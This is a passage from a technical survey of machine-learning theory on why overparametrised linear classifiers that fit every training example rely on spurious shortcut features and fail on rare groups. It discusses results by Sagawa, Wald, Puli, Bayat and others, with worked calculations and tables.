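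They also found that flipped labels limit how far a stronger signal can reduce the error bound. With correct labels, the bound keeps shrinking as μ grows, but with flipped labels it contains a term proportional to ηn/d that does not depend on μ. The simple model has the same limit. With 10% flipped labels and n/d = 0.01, its signal-to-noise ratio never exceeds about 13, however clear the animal is.

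Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) study uneven noise in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*. They use the squared loss, with or without a penalty on the norm, and again assume random label flips. A few directions may have large variance, but the remaining variance must be spread over many more directions than there are examples. The model fits the label errors along these many directions, and a new example is almost orthogonal to the part of the weights that fits these errors. For very large μ, the conditions for benign overfitting match those for linear regression. With flipped labels, however, Tsigler and colleagues prove only a lower bound on performance, which they conjecture is tight.

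### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many models that fit noisy labels generalise imperfectly but do not fail completely. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning procedures by the limit of their expected test error as the number of examples n goes to infinity.

| Type | Limit of the expected test error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest error any classifier can reach | neural networks that stop training early |
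| Tempered | above the lowest possible, but better than random guessing | neural networks trained until they fit every label |
| Catastrophic | random guessing (infinite error in regression) | a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points |

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is a simple case of tempered overfitting. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the best possible error against such labels is 10%, but the rule's error approaches 18% because either the new label or the copied one may be wrong. Mallinar and colleagues similarly found that the test error of a large image network trained to separate animals from vehicles rose with the share of flipped training labels, and more data did not remove the effect. This does not contradict the linear theorems, because Mallinar and colleagues keep the dimension fixed as the number of examples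 grows, whereas the theorems require far more dimensions than examples.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) separates the label noise that a model retains from the part that affects its predictions. Every model that fits all its training labels retains the same amount of label noise, but models differ in how much a prediction on a new input would change if the training sample had been different. On a task with 4,096 examples and noisy labels, a random forest and a full-depth decision tree both fitted the training labels almost perfectly, but the forest's error was 0.5 percentage points above the lowest possible and the tree's was 13.1 points above it.

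In the regression task of Bayat and colleagues, noise inputs with a standard deviation of 0.0001 did little harm, while those with a standard deviation of 0.001 displaced part of the true function. They call the first case benign and the second malign. The weight norm needed for memorising helps to explain the difference. In a linear model, memorising an example takes a squared weight norm of m²/(σ²d), which is a hundred times smaller in the malign case, so the model also memorises what the true function could have explained. Bayat and colleagues call the case with no noise inputs catastrophic, but they apply the term to one fit to a small dataset, whereas Mallinar and colleagues define it by a limit. Removing the noise features helped in the cow and camel simulation because the labels there were correct, whereas the regression targets contain errors.

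### Why low average error does not protect the exceptions

Guarantees of benign overfitting concern the average error on new examples that resemble the training set, and a model can have a low average error while getting every example in a rare group wrong. A classifier could miss every waterbird on land and still be 98.8% accurate on data like the Waterbirds training set.

If the average error fell to zero, the error on any group making up a fixed share of the data would also fall to zero. But if the stable feature is noisy, as in the blurred photographs, the classifier with the lowest average error may rely on the shortcut, and benign overfitting would then bring the model closer to that classifier. The theorems also don't distinguish stable features from shortcuts. In one of Chatterji and Long's examples, each useful feature is binary and matches the label with a fixed probability above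 one half. A background that matches the label 90% of the time fits this description, so using it counts as learning the signal.

The classifier that uses the background and memorises the exceptions would look harmless by the measure Nikolaou proposes. Its memorised noise shifts new predictions by only about 0.06 at d = 10,000, so training on a different set of photographs would hardly change those predictions. But it calls every new cow on a beach a camel. Nikolaou's bound on the error puts this whole failure in a separate term for predictions that are wrong whatever the sample.

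### When fitting every example rules out robustness

A stronger claim is that no method that fits all its training data can avoid the shortcut. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove a version of this claim for linear classifiers. Their data come from two environments with the same stable signal, but the shortcut signal has strength θ = 1 in one and a different strength θ₂ in the other. They measure robust error, the worst error over all shortcut strengths from 1 to −1, where −1 reverses the shortcut completely.

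For suitable signal strengths and a large enough dimension, three statements hold with high probability:

- A two-stage method that does not fit all the training data reaches a robust error as low as desired.
- Some classifier fits all the data with a sizeable margin.
- Any method that fits all the data with at least a given margin has a robust error of at least one half.

Some classifiers that fit the training data in this setting are robust, but no method can use the data to tell them apart from the others. The directions of the stable signal and the shortcut are random, so a learner can build its weights only from whole training examples. When it uses an example's noise to give that example a margin, it also adds the example's shortcut signal to its weights. Doing this for every example adds up the shortcut signals of the larger environment until the shortcut outweighs the stable feature.

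The subtitle of the paper, *Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance*, is accurate as long as one takes "can" seriously. Without noise features, the maximum-margin classifier in the cow and camel model fits every photograph and ignores the background. The theorem also states that damaging signal strengths exist, not that all signal strengths are damaging. It covers balanced environments, but only if the shortcut is nearly absent from the second one and is sufficiently stronger than the stable feature. If the second environment is a true leftover group with θ₂ = −1, the result requires

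k < (n − k)²γ²/288,

where γ is the margin divided by the norm of the weights and the typical length of the noise. At the largest γ the theorem allows, 1/(4√n), this means less than one exception for every 4,600 ordinary examples. Constants in such proofs are seldom tight, but the theorem does not reach the 5% of exceptions in Waterbirds.

The effect also appeared in experiments under milder conditions. Wald and colleagues tested five training methods designed to discourage shortcuts, using 800 examples from one environment and 100 from another that lacked the shortcut. In low dimensions, all five improved robust accuracy over ordinary training, but the advantage faded as the dimension grew and the methods began to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, the researchers trained linear classifiers on random features from a pretrained network, with a penalty on the difference in missed detections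 between the two backgrounds. The penalty stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features and could fit the training set. Their two-stage method first trains one classifier per background and then learns only how to combine the two outputs, so the penalty acts on two weights. With this method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

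## Why the shortcut costs less when the stable feature is noisy

In blurred photographs, some cows look more like camels. To reach zero training error, a classifier that relies on the animal has to memorise these pictures, and one that relies on the background has to memorise the cows on beaches. The classifier with fewer pictures to memorise tends to need smaller weights. Sagawa and colleagues' *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* develops this argument to explain why larger models did worse on rare groups.

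### The model with two noisy features

Their model differs from the cow and camel model in three ways:

- The stable feature is y plus normally distributed noise with variance σ_y².
- The shortcut feature is z plus normally distributed noise with variance σ_z². Its scale B is 1, so neither feature has an advantage in scale.
- The d noise features share a fixed total variance σ²_noise, so memorising one example with margin m takes a squared norm of about m²/σ²_noise instead of m²/d.

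The important assumption is that σ_z is much smaller than σ_y. If σ_y = 1, the stable feature has the wrong sign in 16% of photographs. If σ_z = 0.1, the shortcut feature almost always shows the true background, but the background disagrees with the label in the k exceptions.

### What each feature leaves to memorise

The first classifier ignores the animal, and Sagawa and colleagues give it a shortcut weight of 1.3125. Under their conditions, the shortcut feature stays within 0.2 of +1 or −1 in every training photograph, so it adds at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05 to the margin of each ordinary photograph. It can lower the margin of an exception by as much as 1.2 × 1.3125 = 1.575, so the noise weights add 2.61 to each exception's margin. The squared norm is therefore at most about 1.7 + 6.8k/σ²_noise, as quoted earlier. This bound depends on the number of exceptions but not on the total number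 of examples.

In a classifier that ignores the background, the animal contributes w_y(1 + σ_y·u) to a photograph's margin, where u is a standard normal variable. Raising w_y increases the margin when the bracket is positive and decreases it when the bracket is negative. The probability of a negative bracket is Φ(−1/σ_y), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. At σ_y = 1 this is 16%. The noise weights must therefore add more than 1 to the margin of about 16% of the n photographs, however large w_y is. Under the earlier definition of memorisation with τ = 0.9, this requires a squared norm of at least about 0.13n/σ²_noise.

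The norm needed to fit the data with the shortcut grows with the number of exceptions, k, while the norm needed with the stable feature grows with n, so the shortcut needs the smaller norm when exceptions are rare enough. The two bounds guarantee this when k is below about 1.9% of n.

The bounds are loose, and we can work out the actual costs if the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal. A photograph whose features leave its margin short of 1 by h then adds h²/σ²_noise to the squared norm. Take 100 photographs with 10 exceptions, σ_y = 1 and a shortcut without noise, and assume that σ²_noise is small enough for the feature weights themselves to cost almost nothing by comparison. Choosing the best weights in each case gives these averages:

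| Features the classifier may use | Squared norm of the noise weights, times σ²_noise | Error on new exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 36 | 100% |
| Animal only | 46 | 16% |
| Both | 22 | 58% |

A classifier that uses only the background needs smaller weights to reach the same margin on the training data than one that uses only the animal. The maximum-margin classifier uses both, but it relies on the background enough to get most new exceptions wrong.

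Sagawa and colleagues summarise the mechanism as a preference for memorising as few examples as possible. In this calculation, using the background alone gives a smaller norm than using the animal alone when exceptions make up less than about 13% of the data, which is close to the 16% of examples that the animal alone misclassifies. With σ_y = 0.5, the animal alone misclassifies 2.3% and the threshold drops to about 1.9%. Counting examples is therefore a good rule of thumb here, although the maximum-margin classifier minimises the norm. An exception that needs 2 units of margin from the noise adds four times as much to the squared norm as a blurred photograph that needs 1, but each counts as one example.

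### The theorem

Sagawa and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier fails on rare groups under the following conditions:

- exceptions make up at most 1/2001 of the training set, and there are at least 100 of them;
- σ_y² is at least 1;
- σ_z² is at most 1/(16 log(100(n − k)));
- σ²_noise is at most (n − k)/360,000;
- the number of noise features is large enough.

With high probability over the draw of the training set, the classifier's worst-group error (one minus its worst-group accuracy) is then at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for random guessing. The result holds for both ordinary and reweighted training.

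The first of the proof's two steps limits how many ordinary photographs the classifier can memorise. Its norm can't exceed that of the background-only classifier above, and each memorised photograph adds at least about 0.81/σ²_noise. The classifier therefore memorises at most about 8.4k ordinary photographs, where k is the number of exceptions. This is less than 0.5% of the ordinary photographs when they outnumber the exceptions by 2,000 to 1.

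The second step links this small percentage to the error on new exceptions. Let s be the standard deviation that the noise in the two features adds to a photograph's margin. The features give an ordinary photograph an average margin of w_y + w_z, and the classifier has to memorise it if the actual value falls below 0.1. They give a new exception an average margin of w_y − w_z, and the classifier gets it wrong if the actual value falls below zero. Apart from small corrections,

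- share of ordinary photographs memorised ≥ Φ((0.1 − w_y − w_z)/s),
- error on new exceptions ≥ Φ((w_z − w_y)/s).

A larger shortcut weight lowers the memorised share and raises the error on new exceptions. If we apply the inverse of Φ to both lines and add the results, w_z cancels and the sum is at least −2w_y/s. This is at least −2, because s is at least w_y·σ_y and σ_y is at least 1. The memorised share is below 0.6% even with the corrections, so its term in the sum is below −2.51. The term for new exceptions must then be at least 0.51, which means the error on them is above two thirds.

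For comparison, the theorem also covers a model with no noise features, trained on the reweighted loss. With σ_y² = 1, σ_z² = 0 and one exception in every 2,001 examples, its worst-group error falls below 1/4 as the training set grows. Reweighting makes the ordinary photographs and the exceptions count equally, so the background carries no information about the label. The weights that minimise the expected loss are w_y = 2/σ_y² and w_z = 0, giving an error of 16% on every group. The estimate becomes more variable as exceptions become rarer, so the result requires many of them.

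### How restrictive the conditions are

Together, the first two numbers imply a training set of at least 200,100 examples. At that size, the shortcut's standard deviation can be at most 0.061, so the stable feature must be at least 16 times as noisy as the shortcut. None of the benchmarks comes close to these conditions, even ignoring the n¹² noise features required for the proof. Exceptions make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, a hundred times the share that the theorem allows. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, which is also above the limit.

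The theorem's conditions seem to be restrictive mostly because of the proof technique. In the idealised calculation with orthogonal noise vectors, σ_y = 1 and a noiseless shortcut, the error on new exceptions is 1/2 when exceptions make up about 13% of the data, 2/3 when they make up about 7.5%, and 79% when they make up 5%. The theorem is therefore better read as a proof that the failure can occur than as an estimate of when it starts.

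### Simulations with adjustable groups and noise

Sagawa and colleagues also simulated milder conditions, with 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the shortcut group. Each input had 100 numbers equal to y plus noise of variance 100, and 100 equal to z plus noise of variance 1. Averaging each set of 100 divides its noise variance by 100, so this corresponds to σ_y² = 1 and σ_z² = 0.01. They added no separate noise features, because a large enough model can memorise an example through the random variation in these 200 numbers.

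The model was logistic regression on random features, which are random combinations of the inputs with negative values set to zero. Using more random features makes the model larger. The loss was reweighted so that every group counted equally.

The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. As model size increased, average error fell, but worst-group error rose to a plateau near 55%. The large models fitted every training example and did very well on new examples from the shortcut group. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, and the reweighted loss penalises it heavily for getting them wrong, so it has to use the stable feature.

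The plateau is close to the 58% that the orthogonal calculation gives for 10% exceptions. This agreement is expected, because Sagawa and colleagues found that the random-feature model and the linear model with explicit noise features had nearly the same worst-group error once both were heavily overparametrised. Their errors differed when the models were very small, because a handful of random features can't represent even the stable feature properly.

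Three changes to the data made the harm from larger models disappear:

- **No shortcut.** When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise centred on zero, an overparametrised model had the best worst-group error.
- **Equal groups.** With as many exceptions as ordinary examples, overparametrised models beat all the smaller ones on the worst group.
- **A noisier shortcut.** The researchers kept the noise in the stable feature fixed and varied the noise in the shortcut. Small models did better than large ones only if the shortcut was at least about as informative as the stable feature.

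The second and third changes are good tests of the memorisation argument, since each changes how many examples one of the features leaves to be memorised. Noise in the shortcut hardly affected small models, which suggests that they weren't using the shortcut much. A larger shortcut group did hurt them, though less than it hurt large models.

### Larger models on CelebA and Waterbirds

The experiments on real images followed the same plan. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet10, a small convolutional network, and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from the features of a fixed, pretrained network. Both experiments used the reweighted loss.

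| Dataset | Best small model, worst-group training error | Best small model, worst-group test error | Models with zero training error, worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% (width 1) | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% (90 random features) | 26.6% | at least 42.4% |

On both datasets, average test error fell as model size increased. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they had fitted every training example in those groups.

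Without reweighting, model size made little difference to the worst group's error, which was above 50% on CelebA at every size and about 44% on Waterbirds. The lowest average errors were 4.6% and 4.2%. The paper's title therefore needs qualifying, since larger models did worse on rare groups mainly because they lost the benefit of reweighting, as the maximum-margin theory predicts. Discarding ordinary examples until the groups were equal in size, which, unlike reweighting, changes the maximum-margin classifier, let large models do well on the worst group.

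A weight penalty strong enough to keep large models from fitting all the training data also restored some of the benefit. Combined with reweighting, it lowered their worst-group error considerably but raised their average error. It did little for models trained without reweighting. Size still mattered on CelebA, where a small model still had the lowest worst-group error.

These experiments fit the memorisation argument, but they test it less directly than the simulations do. Widening a network changes how it learns features as well as how much it can memorise, and researchers can't control the noise in hair colour or bird shape. Waterbirds is the cleaner test because the image features were fixed. A frozen network trained for another task may well represent the bird less clearly than the background. That would make the stable feature noisy in the model's sense, but Sagawa and colleagues did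 not measure this.

### The shortcut carries real information here

The main objection to this explanation is that the most accurate predictor also uses the shortcut when the stable feature is noisy. Nagarajan and colleagues raise this objection against Sagawa and colleagues, and Puli and colleagues extend it to Wald and colleagues. In their view, neither of the criticised settings can explain why models use a shortcut when the stable feature determines the label.

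We can check how much of the failure this explains. With σ_y = 1 and a noiseless shortcut, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has w_y = 2 and w_z = log((n − k)/k). The table compares this predictor's error on new exceptions with that of the maximum-margin classifier from the orthogonal calculation.

| Exceptions in the training data | Most accurate predictor | Maximum-margin classifier |
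|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 39% |
| 10% | 54% | 58% |
| 5% | 68% | 79% |
| 0.05% | over 99% | over 99% |

The maximum-margin classifier relies on the shortcut somewhat more than the most accurate predictor does, but most of the failure would remain even if training found that predictor exactly. The two are almost equally bad at the share of exceptions in the theorem. The plateau near 55% in the simulation is also about what the most accurate predictor would score.

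However, the objection applies to ordinary training, and the main experiments used a reweighted loss. The best predictor for that loss ignores the shortcut, and small models came reasonably close to it. Large models did not, because they could memorise the exceptions, after which the extra weight on those examples no longer had much effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore explain why reweighting fails in large models, but they explain less well why a model would use a shortcut that it doesn't need.

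Counting memorised examples gives the wrong intuition for that second question. A perfect stable feature leaves no examples to memorise, while the shortcut still leaves k, so by that count, the model should use the stable feature. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a less noisy shortcut need not hold. They suggest that an accurate classifier based on the stable feature may exist, but that training doesn't favour it because its weight norm is large.

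A later result suggests that noise in the stable feature is not essential. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, study a linear model in which every input dimension has noise of variance 1. Let S_y and S_z be the squared strengths of the stable and shortcut signals, and let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For an exponential version of cross-entropy with any fixed weights on the groups, they prove that the worst-group error is at least

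Q( c·(S_y + S_z)·√(n/d)·[ k/(n − k) + (S_y − S_z)/(S_y + S_z) + a small term ] ),

where c is a constant. The bound gets higher as exceptions become rarer and as the shortcut gets stronger relative to the stable feature. It does not require exceptions to be as rare as 1 in 2,001, and the dimension only has to exceed a constant times n² log n, far less than n¹².

If the stable signal is at least as strong as the shortcut, the bound stays below one half, so it can't show that a model does worse than guessing. The paper's worked example is also too extreme to be useful because its formulas imply less than one exception in the training set, though the theorem also covers milder cases. In a simulation with 200 examples and equally strong signals, Behnia and colleagues found that the worst-group error of the maximum-margin classifier did not fall as the dimension grew.

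This result is relevant to the objection because the stable signal is strong. The theorem requires S_y to be at least a large constant times log n, so a classifier aligned with the direction of the stable signal would make almost no errors. The most accurate predictor on the training distribution would also get nearly every exception right, because evidence this strong outweighs the background. Cross-entropy training can still produce a classifier that does poorly on exceptions, and the extra information in the shortcut can't be the reason.

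## Why the shortcut can win when the stable feature is perfect

When the animal determines the label without error, the classifier that uses only the animal has a squared weight norm of 1. The classifier that uses the background and memorises the exceptions has a squared norm of about

1/B² + 4k/d.

With B = 10, 100 exceptions and 20,000 noise features, this is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. A classifier that relies on the animal has nothing to memorise, but one that relies on the shortcut and memorises the 100 exceptional photographs has much smaller weights. Puli and colleagues base their explanation of shortcut learning on this comparison.

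### The simulation

The data follow the cow and camel model, with inputs [B·z, y, δ], where the noise features δ are independent standard normals. The background z equals the label y with probability 0.9 in the training data and 0.1 in the test data.

The main run used B = 10, 1,000 training examples and 300 input dimensions, of which 298 are noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was around 10⁻⁹ and training accuracy was 100%, but test accuracy was below 40%. The model got about 90% of new ordinary examples right and about 30% of new exceptions. Its loss on the training exceptions went to zero, but the way it fitted them did not carry over to new ones.

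We can work out the relative sizes of the weights from these two accuracies. Let a = w_y and s = B·w_z, as before, and let r = ‖w_e‖, the standard deviation of the error that the noise weights add on a new photograph. An accuracy of 90% means that a + s is about 1.28r, and an accuracy of 30% means that a − s is about −0.52r. The background therefore contributes about 2.4 times as much as the animal. The typical noise error, r, is slightly larger than the background's contribution, which is why the model gets a tenth of the new ordinary examples wrong.

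### Theorem 1 and its proof

Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the background than on the animal when exceptions are rare, the dimension is high and the background has a large scale. For constants C₁, C₂ and N₀, suppose that

- n > N₀ and k < n/10,
- d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n),
- B > C₂·√(d/k).

Then B·w_z > w_y with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) over the draw of the training set. The margin of a new exception is then normally distributed with negative mean w_y − B·w_z, so the classifier gets at most half of the new exceptions right.

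The proof splits all classifiers that fit the data with margins of at least 1 into those with B·w_z > w_y and those with B·w_z ≤ w_y. It then shows that the smallest norm in the first set is smaller than the smallest norm in the second.

For the first set, one example is enough. Puli and colleagues use a classifier that ignores the animal and memorises the exceptions with noise weights proportional to Σ y_i δ_i. These weights raise the exceptions' margins in proportion to d and change the other margins only in proportion to √(kd). When d is much larger than k log n, the classifier's squared norm is therefore about 4k/d + 1/B².

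The second set needs a lower bound that holds for every classifier in it, including those that combine the animal with memorised noise. Puli and colleagues derive it from convex duality, but we can get the same bound by averaging margins. Take all k exceptions and 9k ordinary photographs. Their average margin must be at least 1, and it has three parts:

- The animal contributes w_y.
- The background contributes 0.8·B·w_z, because it helps nine photographs for every one it hurts. In this set, that is at most 0.8·w_y.
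- The noise contributes at most ‖w_e‖·√(d/(10k)), because the average of 10k independent noise vectors has a length of about √(d/(10k)).

So 1.8·w_y + ‖w_e‖·√(d/(10k)) must be at least 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared norm is then at least

1/(3.24 + d/(10k)),

which is close to 10k/d when d is much larger than 32k. The background wins if 4k/d + 1/B² is below 10k/d, which requires B to be above about 0.41·√(d/k).

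The 10% limit on exceptions comes from the choice of 9k ordinary photographs. Averaging over the whole training set would give a lower bound near n/d for large d. The same argument would then work for any share of exceptions below a quarter, provided B is large enough.

The norm comparison also predicts that penalising large weights will not make a model switch to using the animal, since using the animal requires larger weights. Puli and colleagues tested this with B = 10, 1,000 examples and 800 dimensions. A penalty with a coefficient of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%, so it reduced overfitting somewhat. Smaller penalties made little difference, and larger ones gave worse test accuracy than no penalty.

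### The constants

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but formulas in the proof give a C₁ of about 5.6 million and a C₂ of about 0.69. With these values, the theorem requires about 4.5 billion noise features and a B of about 4,600 for 1,000 examples and 100 exceptions. The simulation had 298 noise features and a B of 10, so the theorem does not cover it. Even with C₁ = 1, the condition would require about 800 noise features.

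The constants are this large because the proof uses loose bounds on random overlaps. At n = 1,000, it allows overlaps between noise vectors to be up to 58 times their typical size, though a limit of about 5 times would give the same confidence.

The share of exceptions is also random, so to guarantee that it stays below 10%, Puli and colleagues require the background to match the label with a probability of 0.9 + √(log(3n)/n). This probability is 0.99 at n = 1,000 and approaches 0.9 as n grows.

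The argument itself works at much more realistic sizes. With n = 1,000, k = 100, d = 20,000 and B = 10, a classifier that uses the background, memorises the exceptions and cancels all interference has a squared norm of about 0.031. Any classifier that relies on the animal at least as much as on the background has a squared norm of at least 0.043. The maximum-margin classifier must therefore rely more on the background.

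### A worked example

Puli and colleagues do not calculate the maximum-margin classifier itself, but we can do so if we assume that the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal and all have squared length d. Raising one photograph's margin by h through its noise then adds h²/d to the squared norm. The features leave each ordinary photograph short of a margin of 1 by 1 − a − s, and each exception short by 1 − a + s. The total to minimise is

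a² + s²/B² + ((n − k)/d)(1 − a − s)² + (k/d)(1 − a + s)².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

a/(1 − a) = n/d − ((n − 2k)/d)² / (n/d + 1/B²),

s = (1 − a)·((n − 2k)/d) / (n/d + 1/B²).

For n = 1,000, k = 100, d = 20,000 and B = 10, the solution is a ≈ 0.023 and s ≈ 0.65. The noise adds the remaining 0.33 to each ordinary photograph's margin and 1.63 to each exception's. On new photographs, the noise weights add an error of only about 0.13, so the classifier gets nearly all ordinary photographs right and nearly all exceptions wrong.

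The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Animal, a | Background, s | New ordinary photographs right | New exceptions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023 | 0.65 | 100% | 0% |
| k = 10 | 0.010 | 0.81 | 100% | 0% |
| k = 300 | 0.042 | 0.32 | 97% | 8% |
| k = 500 | 0.048 | 0 | 59% | 59% |
| d = 5,000 | 0.072 | 0.71 | 100% | 1% |
| d = 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 99% | 1% |
| B = 2 | 0.043 | 0.13 | 81% | 33% |
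| B = 1 | 0.046 | 0.04 | 66% | 52% |

The background outweighs the animal until exceptions make up about 47% of the training data. The scale B matters more than the share of exceptions. At B = 1, the two features need equally large weights, and the classifier mostly memorises every photograph. With a million noise features, memorising takes such small weights that the background supplies only 7% of each ordinary photograph's margin, though this is still far more than the animal supplies.

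The support-vector coefficients show why the classifier uses the background when there are noise features. Without noise features, the average exception needs nine times the coefficient of the average ordinary photograph, which leaves the background with no weight. In this example, each photograph's coefficient is its noise contribution divided by d, and an exception has only five times the coefficient of an ordinary photograph (1.63 against 0.33). This is enough to bring the exception's margin to 1 because its own noise makes the largest positive contribution. The ordinary photographs therefore keep the larger total coefficient, which gives the background weight.

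In this example, every training photograph has a margin of exactly 1, so the training margins do not distinguish this classifier from one that uses only the animal. Puli and colleagues designed their alternative losses to produce uniform margins, but their guarantee that such margins rule out the shortcut assumes fewer dimensions than examples.

### A perfect feature can be faint

The row with k = 500 shows a weakness in this example. With equal groups, the background carries no information and gets no weight, yet the classifier gets only 59% of new photographs right. Removing the background from the data gives the same result. As in the earlier example without a background, the animal is so faint that memorising every photograph takes smaller weights than using the animal.

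To isolate the effect of the shortcut, we need a stronger animal feature. Let its value be μy, as before. When B is very large, the background outweighs the animal if

μ² < d(n − 2k) / (4k(n − k)).

For rare exceptions the right-hand side is close to d/(4k), so the condition holds roughly when using the animal takes a larger squared norm (1/μ²) than memorising the exceptions (4k/d). With 1,000 photographs, 100 exceptions and 20,000 noise features, the threshold for μ² is about 44.

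When μ² = 20 and the background has ten times the scale of the animal, the animal contributes 0.27 to each margin and the background 0.58, and the maximum-margin classifier gets only about 0.1% of new exceptions right. Without the background, it gets practically every new photograph right, so in this case the shortcut causes the errors.

If μ = 10, μ² is above the threshold and the classifier gets nearly all new exceptions right, however large B is. The explanation therefore applies only if the stable feature is weak compared with the noise, even though it predicts the label perfectly. This could be true of a bird that fills a small part of an image, but a feature can determine the label without being weak.

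### With fewer dimensions than examples

Earlier explanations by Sagawa and colleagues and by Wald and colleagues assume an overparametrised model. Puli and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary, and Corollary 1 is their formal version of the claim. If d = τn with τ below 1, Theorem 1 still applies when

k < n·min(1/10, τ/(C₁ log(3n))),

provided B is large enough. The reason is that the theorem compares the dimension with the number of exceptions, not with the total number of examples. A model can have too few dimensions to memorise the whole training set and still have plenty for a small leftover group.

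The permitted share of exceptions shrinks as n grows, so the corollary never covers a fixed share such as 10%. With the constants from the proof, the corollary allows no exceptions unless there are more than 100 million training examples.

A different calculation gives more useful numbers. For Gaussian noise and large n, a classifier can fit all the training data without the animal once d/n exceeds the smallest value, over all t, of

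(1 − k/n)·E[max(0, u − t)²] + (k/n)·E[max(0, u + t)²],

where u is a standard normal variable, E denotes an average over u, and t is the background's contribution divided by the norm of the noise weights. With 10% exceptions, the smallest value is about 0.256. So with 1,000 examples, a model needs about 256 noise features to fit everything from the background and the noise. With no informative background at all, it would need about 500.

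This threshold fits another run by Puli and colleagues, with 200 dimensions instead of 300. The trained model gave the background a positive weight but still classified all the test data correctly. With so few noise features, no classifier can fit the exceptions without using the animal. Puli and colleagues use this run to argue that a positive shortcut weight is not evidence of failure, and that one has to compare w_z with w_y. They make this point against Nagarajan and colleagues, whose theory of geometric skew shows when the shortcut weight is positive.

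Being able to fit the data without the animal doesn't mean that doing so takes small weights. The same type of calculation also gives the approximate maximum-margin classifier. For n = 1,000, 298 noise features and B = 10, it gives:

| Exceptions, k | Animal, a | Background, s | New exceptions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | about 100% |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 82% |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 32% |
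| 10 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 1% |

The bottom row supports Puli and colleagues' main claim at a realistic size. With 1% exceptions and more than three times as many examples as dimensions, the maximum-margin classifier gets almost every new exception wrong. If we remove the background, it uses only the animal and makes no errors. This example is cleaner than the one with 20,000 noise features because the animal feature needs no strengthening. With 10% exceptions, the background outweighs the animal once there are about 740 noise features, which is still fewer than the number of examples.

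However, the top row, which corresponds to the main simulation, disagrees with the reported result. The Euclidean maximum-margin classifier should get nearly all new exceptions right, but the trained model got about 30% right. The formula is exact only for large n, but random variation at n = 1,000 is too small to explain the gap. So the model trained in that simulation is probably not the classifier that Theorem 1 describes.

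One possible reason is that training had not converged, since the direction of the weights settles slowly. Another is that Puli and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the run with a weight penalty. Adam tends to minimise the maximum norm, and memorising increases that norm much less than it increases the Euclidean norm. Repeating the calculation with the maximum norm gives a classifier that gets roughly 85% of new ordinary examples and 20% of new exceptions right, close to the reported 90% and 30%. Under either explanation, the failure in the simulation is real, but it is weaker evidence for the Euclidean theory than it appears.

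In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Puli and colleagues write that a bias toward maximum margins "may be unsuitable" for tasks with a perfect stable feature. The longer version of the paper has "is unsuitable", but "may be" fits the evidence better because the outcome depends on the number of exceptions, the number of noise features and the strength of the stable feature.

### The same model with and without noise features

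Bayat and colleagues state the role of noise features as a single theorem, which accompanies their simulation of the cow and camel case. They train a linear model on cross-entropy with a penalty λ‖w‖²/2, and let n go to infinity while λ shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√n. The background must match the label in more than 50.1% of training examples. Their Theorem 2.2 then makes three claims:

- The model classifies every training example correctly.
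- If the strength σ of the noise features goes to zero, the model predicts the true label of new examples.
- If σ stays above zero, d is much larger than log n, and B is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m is the number of ordinary examples, the model predicts the background of new examples.

The second claim agrees with the earlier calculation, which had no noise features. The third describes the most extreme form of the failure, in which the model's answers on new photographs depend only on the background.

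The proof writes the weights as a sum over training examples, as in the support-vector conditions. Up to the sign of the label, all ordinary examples have nearly the same coefficient, and all exceptions have nearly the same coefficient as each other, so only two numbers are unknown. Without noise features, the exceptions can get a positive margin only if w_y is at least B·w_z. Noise features remove this restriction, and the proof then uses Puli and colleagues' Theorem 1 to conclude that B·w_z is larger than w_y.

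That last step needs stronger assumptions than those in Theorem 2.2. Theorem 1 requires exceptions to make up less than 10% of the data, whereas Bayat and colleagues allow almost half. It also requires d to be at least a large multiple of k·log(3n), not just much larger than log n. Bayat and colleagues give the theorem with the same conditions in the version published at ICLR, so that version has the same gap.

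The weaker condition on d can't be sufficient. Suppose d = √n, which is much larger than log n when n is large. A linear model with so few weights per example performs almost equally well on training data and on new data from the same source. It therefore can't fit all the training exceptions, which are a fixed share of the data, and also get all the new exceptions wrong.

The condition on the share of exceptions is probably stricter than necessary, since the background still outweighed the animal in the worked example with 30% exceptions. The condition on d must depend on the number of exceptions in some way, because the model has to fit each exception through that example's own noise. For a fixed share of exceptions, the number of noise features must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of examples.

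## How dataset geometry and slow training add to shortcut use

In the cow and camel model, a separate block of noise features makes memorisation possible. Real photographs have no such block, because the pixels that show the animal also hold the incidental details of the picture. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore study data with only a shortcut and one or more stable features. They find two reasons a linear model still uses the shortcut. Geometric skew comes from how the training examples are arranged, and it affects the maximum-margin classifier itself. Statistical skew comes from how slowly gradient descent approaches that classifier.

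### Tasks that should be easy

Nagarajan and colleagues call a task easy to learn if it meets five conditions:

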